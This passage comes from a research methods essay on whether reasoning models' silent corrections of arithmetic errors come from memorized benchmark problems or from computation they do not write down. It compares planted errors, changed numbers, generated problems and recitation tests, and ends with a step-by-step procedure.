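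A stricter test would let the model write only a number after its thinking ends. If R1-32B answered 18 after ending its thinking with 20, it could not have reworked the problem in writing between the two.

### Why natural errors are different

A planted error usually falls on a step the model would have got right. Without planted errors, R1-32B's thinking reached the correct result on about 94% of GSM8K problems, so a second attempt in the answer will usually succeed. Natural errors are concentrated on problems that the model misreads or can't calculate, where a second attempt is likely to fail too. This could explain much of the gap between the recovery rates for planted and natural errors, even if the model has no ability that is specific to planted ones.

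The source of the error may also matter. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had Llama 3.1 405B alter the beginnings of other models' solutions, for instance by changing an overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay. They warn that mistakes written by another model may be unusually easy to recover from. Researchers who run a model themselves can instead plant a wrong continuation that the model gives a high probability, or reuse an error it made on its own.

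Silver and colleagues tested seven models on GSM8K problems and on versions from GSM-Symbolic, which puts new numbers into the same templates. After an error in its own solution, Qwen 2.5 72B solved 39% of the originals and 46% of the new versions. QwQ solved 66% and 70%, while R1 fell from 90% to 80%. If remembering the originals generally helped models recover from errors, most models should have done worse on the new versions. But these rates combine open and silent corrections, so recall could still play a larger part in the silent ones.

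### Changing the numbers or the wording

Researchers can also alter the problem instead of the reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* did this to separate recall from unwritten computation. It tested three distilled R1 models on 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. The researchers made the models answer immediately, without writing any reasoning first. They kept the problems that a model solved in at least one of ten attempts and edited each in two ways.

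| Edit | Prediction if the model remembers | Prediction if it computes | English results, without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number changes slightly | It repeats the old answer | It gives a new answer | Old answer on 27% to 32% of problems |
| Only the wording changes | It may fail | It still gives the right answer | Right answer on 70% to 86% of problems |

The researchers conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly compute. The result for changed numbers supports this, since the old answer never appeared in ten attempts on about 70% of the problems. Memory probably doesn't explain all of the other 30%. For example, the old answer was still correct after about 10% of the edits. An arithmetic mistake can also produce the old answer when the edit changes a number by only 1 or 2.

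The result for changed wording is harder to interpret. The test included some problems that the model had solved only once in ten attempts, by luck, so the success rate would probably have dropped even on a second run with the original wording. The researchers would need to rerun the unchanged problems to measure that drop.

A model can also recall a memorized answer when the problem has been reworded. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes Chinese translations of MATH-500 problems found in candidate training data. Some asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The translations shared almost no text with the originals, and the developers removed them before training. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter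 model to GPT-4's level. A right answer to a reworded problem is therefore weak evidence against recall, and researchers should change the numbers.

Removing the written reasoning shows what a model can work out without writing. On AIME problems, correct answers largely disappeared without much written reasoning. It is therefore more plausible that a model corrected one product in a school problem without writing out the work than that it solved a whole contest problem that way.

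### Does an altered problem test anything new?

Balunovic and colleagues object that altered problems require the same reasoning patterns as the originals, so altering them doesn't remove contamination completely. Nwadike and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may complete the next one as a familiar pattern.

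This is a strong objection to using altered problems to measure how well models handle unfamiliar mathematics. It matters less for silent corrections, because the question there is where a particular number came from. If the shop sells pens in boxes of 14, Mira buys 98 and has 83 left after giving away 15. A model that has memorized the original problem may know to multiply and then subtract, but the numbers it memorized are 84 and 69, not 98 and 83.

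Changing the numbers in an existing problem can also provide evidence of recall, which a new problem rarely does. If the model miscalculates 7 × 14 as 84 and continues with that value, it probably retrieved 84 from the original problem.

### Problems made by a program

A program can produce as many new problems as a study needs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues built the RandomCalculation set this way for *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Their program combines whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes into random expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate. It produced 1,000 problems for each number of steps.

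With a set this large, researchers could compare rates of silent correction, which they can't do with contests because those have too few problems. A separate program can check the arithmetic in each written step, so the study would depend less on a model as judge. Researchers should use only problems with whole-number results. One printed answer is 8586.00036544592, and a model that rarely gets the final value exactly right will rarely produce a silent correction.

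Generated arithmetic has little in common with the problems people give to models, since it contains no story that a model could misread or proof that it could skip. A model may also have memorized small facts used in a new expression, such as 7 × 12 = 84, which appears in multiplication tables. Using memorized facts is part of ordinary arithmetic, but it can't account for a value such as 4,617 × 83.

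More elaborate generated problems can be too hard. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked three models to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. The models solved 84% to 90% of 90 problems from public sources. On 180 new problems, some handmade and others derived from random machines, accuracy was 30 to 64 percentage points lower. Shelat and colleagues take the drop as a sign that success on the public problems came mainly from memorization.

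But many of the new problems were also harder. One public problem asks for strings whose third-to-last letter is *a*. Its new counterpart asks for strings whose fourth-to-last letter is *a* and in which *bb* never comes before an *a*. Shelat and colleagues rated 41% of the new set as hard, and those problems require machines with at least 13 states or combine five or more conditions. The drop therefore doesn't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. A generator could avoid this by producing new problems that match the public ones in machine size and number of conditions.

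### Asking a model to finish the question

A recitation test gives a model the opening of a problem and checks whether it can supply the rest. Wu and colleagues used this test to explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even after training with random rewards. One problem, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given that opening, Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model, completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

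The table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing its first 60%. AMC is an easier US contest, and the LiveMathBench problems come from the May 2025 version of that collection. A base model is a model that has not been post-trained.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B, base | Qwen3-14B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 43.6% | 7.4% |
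| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 48.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 60% of each problem, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The missing part often contains information needed to solve the problem, so reasoning is a poor explanation for so many correct answers. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's figure fell to 2%.

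The zeros on newer problems help to validate the test, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out in 2024 and can't have been trained on the 2025 AIME. But each problem has to be cut off early enough, because the last few words of a contest problem are often predictable. When the researchers showed the models 80% of each problem, Qwen completed 16.7% of the 2025 AIME problems exactly and Llama completed 10%. Running the test on problems that a model can't have been trained on gives the rate of such false alarms.

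A model that recites a problem has almost certainly seen it. This doesn't prove that a particular corrected value in its solution came from memory, and the recited Putnam problems couldn't prove that either. But if a model can recite a problem in which it made a silent correction, recall becomes a much more likely explanation for the correction.

### Why failure to recite proves little

The two Qwen3-14B columns show that a negative result can be badly misleading. The base model recited almost half of the AMC problems. The post-trained model recited none, even though it was built from the base model and its training therefore included everything the base model had seen. Someone who tested only the post-trained model might have concluded that the AMC problems were new to it.

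The post-trained model may still have retained problems it could not recite. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it answered 24.8% correctly, more than three times the share it could recite. Some of those answers may have been guesses or come from problems whose missing words didn't matter. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B answered 15% correctly, although its base model could recite hardly any of the problems.

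Post-training teaches a model to respond to a request rather than continue a text, which may be enough to stop it from reciting a problem. The format of the request can also affect the result, which fell from 53.6% to 20.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when Wu and colleagues put the partial problems into its chat format. A model may also have learned a problem from a translation, or remember the answer but not the wording of the question. In any of these cases, it could restore a correct value but fail to recite the problem.

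More technical tests can fail in the same way. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that reinforcement learning weakened the signals that ten detection methods rely on, while the inflated scores remained. *Excess Separability* (2026) probed the activations of a small model that had memorized test items after 50 exposures and found no signs of familiarity.

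Qwen3 has no stated training cutoff, and its score of zero on a recitation test of the 2025 AIME doesn't show whether the exam was in its training data. Researchers should run recitation tests on the base model if its weights are public, and treat a negative result as inconclusive.

### Combining the checks

No single check removes all the explanations for a silent correction. The table shows which of them each check can remove.

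| Check | Recall | Unwritten computation | Loose notation | Judge's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff problems | Yes, if there are no near-duplicates | No | No | No |
| Errors planted in public problems | No | No | Yes | Partly, because the error is known |
| Changed numbers | Yes, for values from the original | No | No | No |
| Changed wording | Only word-for-word recall | No | No | No |
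| Generated arithmetic | Yes, except for common number facts | No | Mostly | Partly, if a program checks the steps |
| Recitation | No, but success supports it | No | No | No |
| Asking for a value without steps | No | Largely, if the model keeps failing | No | No |
| Reading the solution by hand | No | No | Yes | Yes |

For a silent correction on a public problem, the best approach is to take the error the model made and reproduce it with new numbers. Suppose an open-weight model wrote 7 × 12 = 86 in the pen problem and then continued with 84. A researcher could proceed as follows:

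1. Read the solution to confirm that the 86 is a miscalculation, not loose notation or a copying error, and that no later step mentions it.
2. Give the base model the opening of the problem and see whether it supplies the 7 boxes and the 15 pens.
3. Change the box size to 14 and check that the model can solve the new problem.
4. Replace the first step of the model's new solution with "7 × 14 = 100", worded as the model worded its original error, and sample 30 continuations.
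5. Ask for 7 × 14 several times without allowing any written steps.

If the model continues with 98 − 15 = 83 and doesn't mention the error, recall of the original problem can't explain the correction. If it also gives 98 without written steps, the leading explanation is that it computed the value without writing the computation down. If it writes 84 or 69, it is probably recalling the original. If it writes 100 − 15 = 85, it has carried the error through. If the model silently corrects such an error one time in ten, 30 continuations give a 96% chance of seeing at least one case.

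The procedure can trace individual corrections, but it can't measure how often the model makes them unprompted, because the researcher has supplied the error. To measure that, the model has to make its own mistakes on problems it hasn't seen. The researcher should therefore also test the model on every suitable post-cutoff problem available, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for any silent correction.
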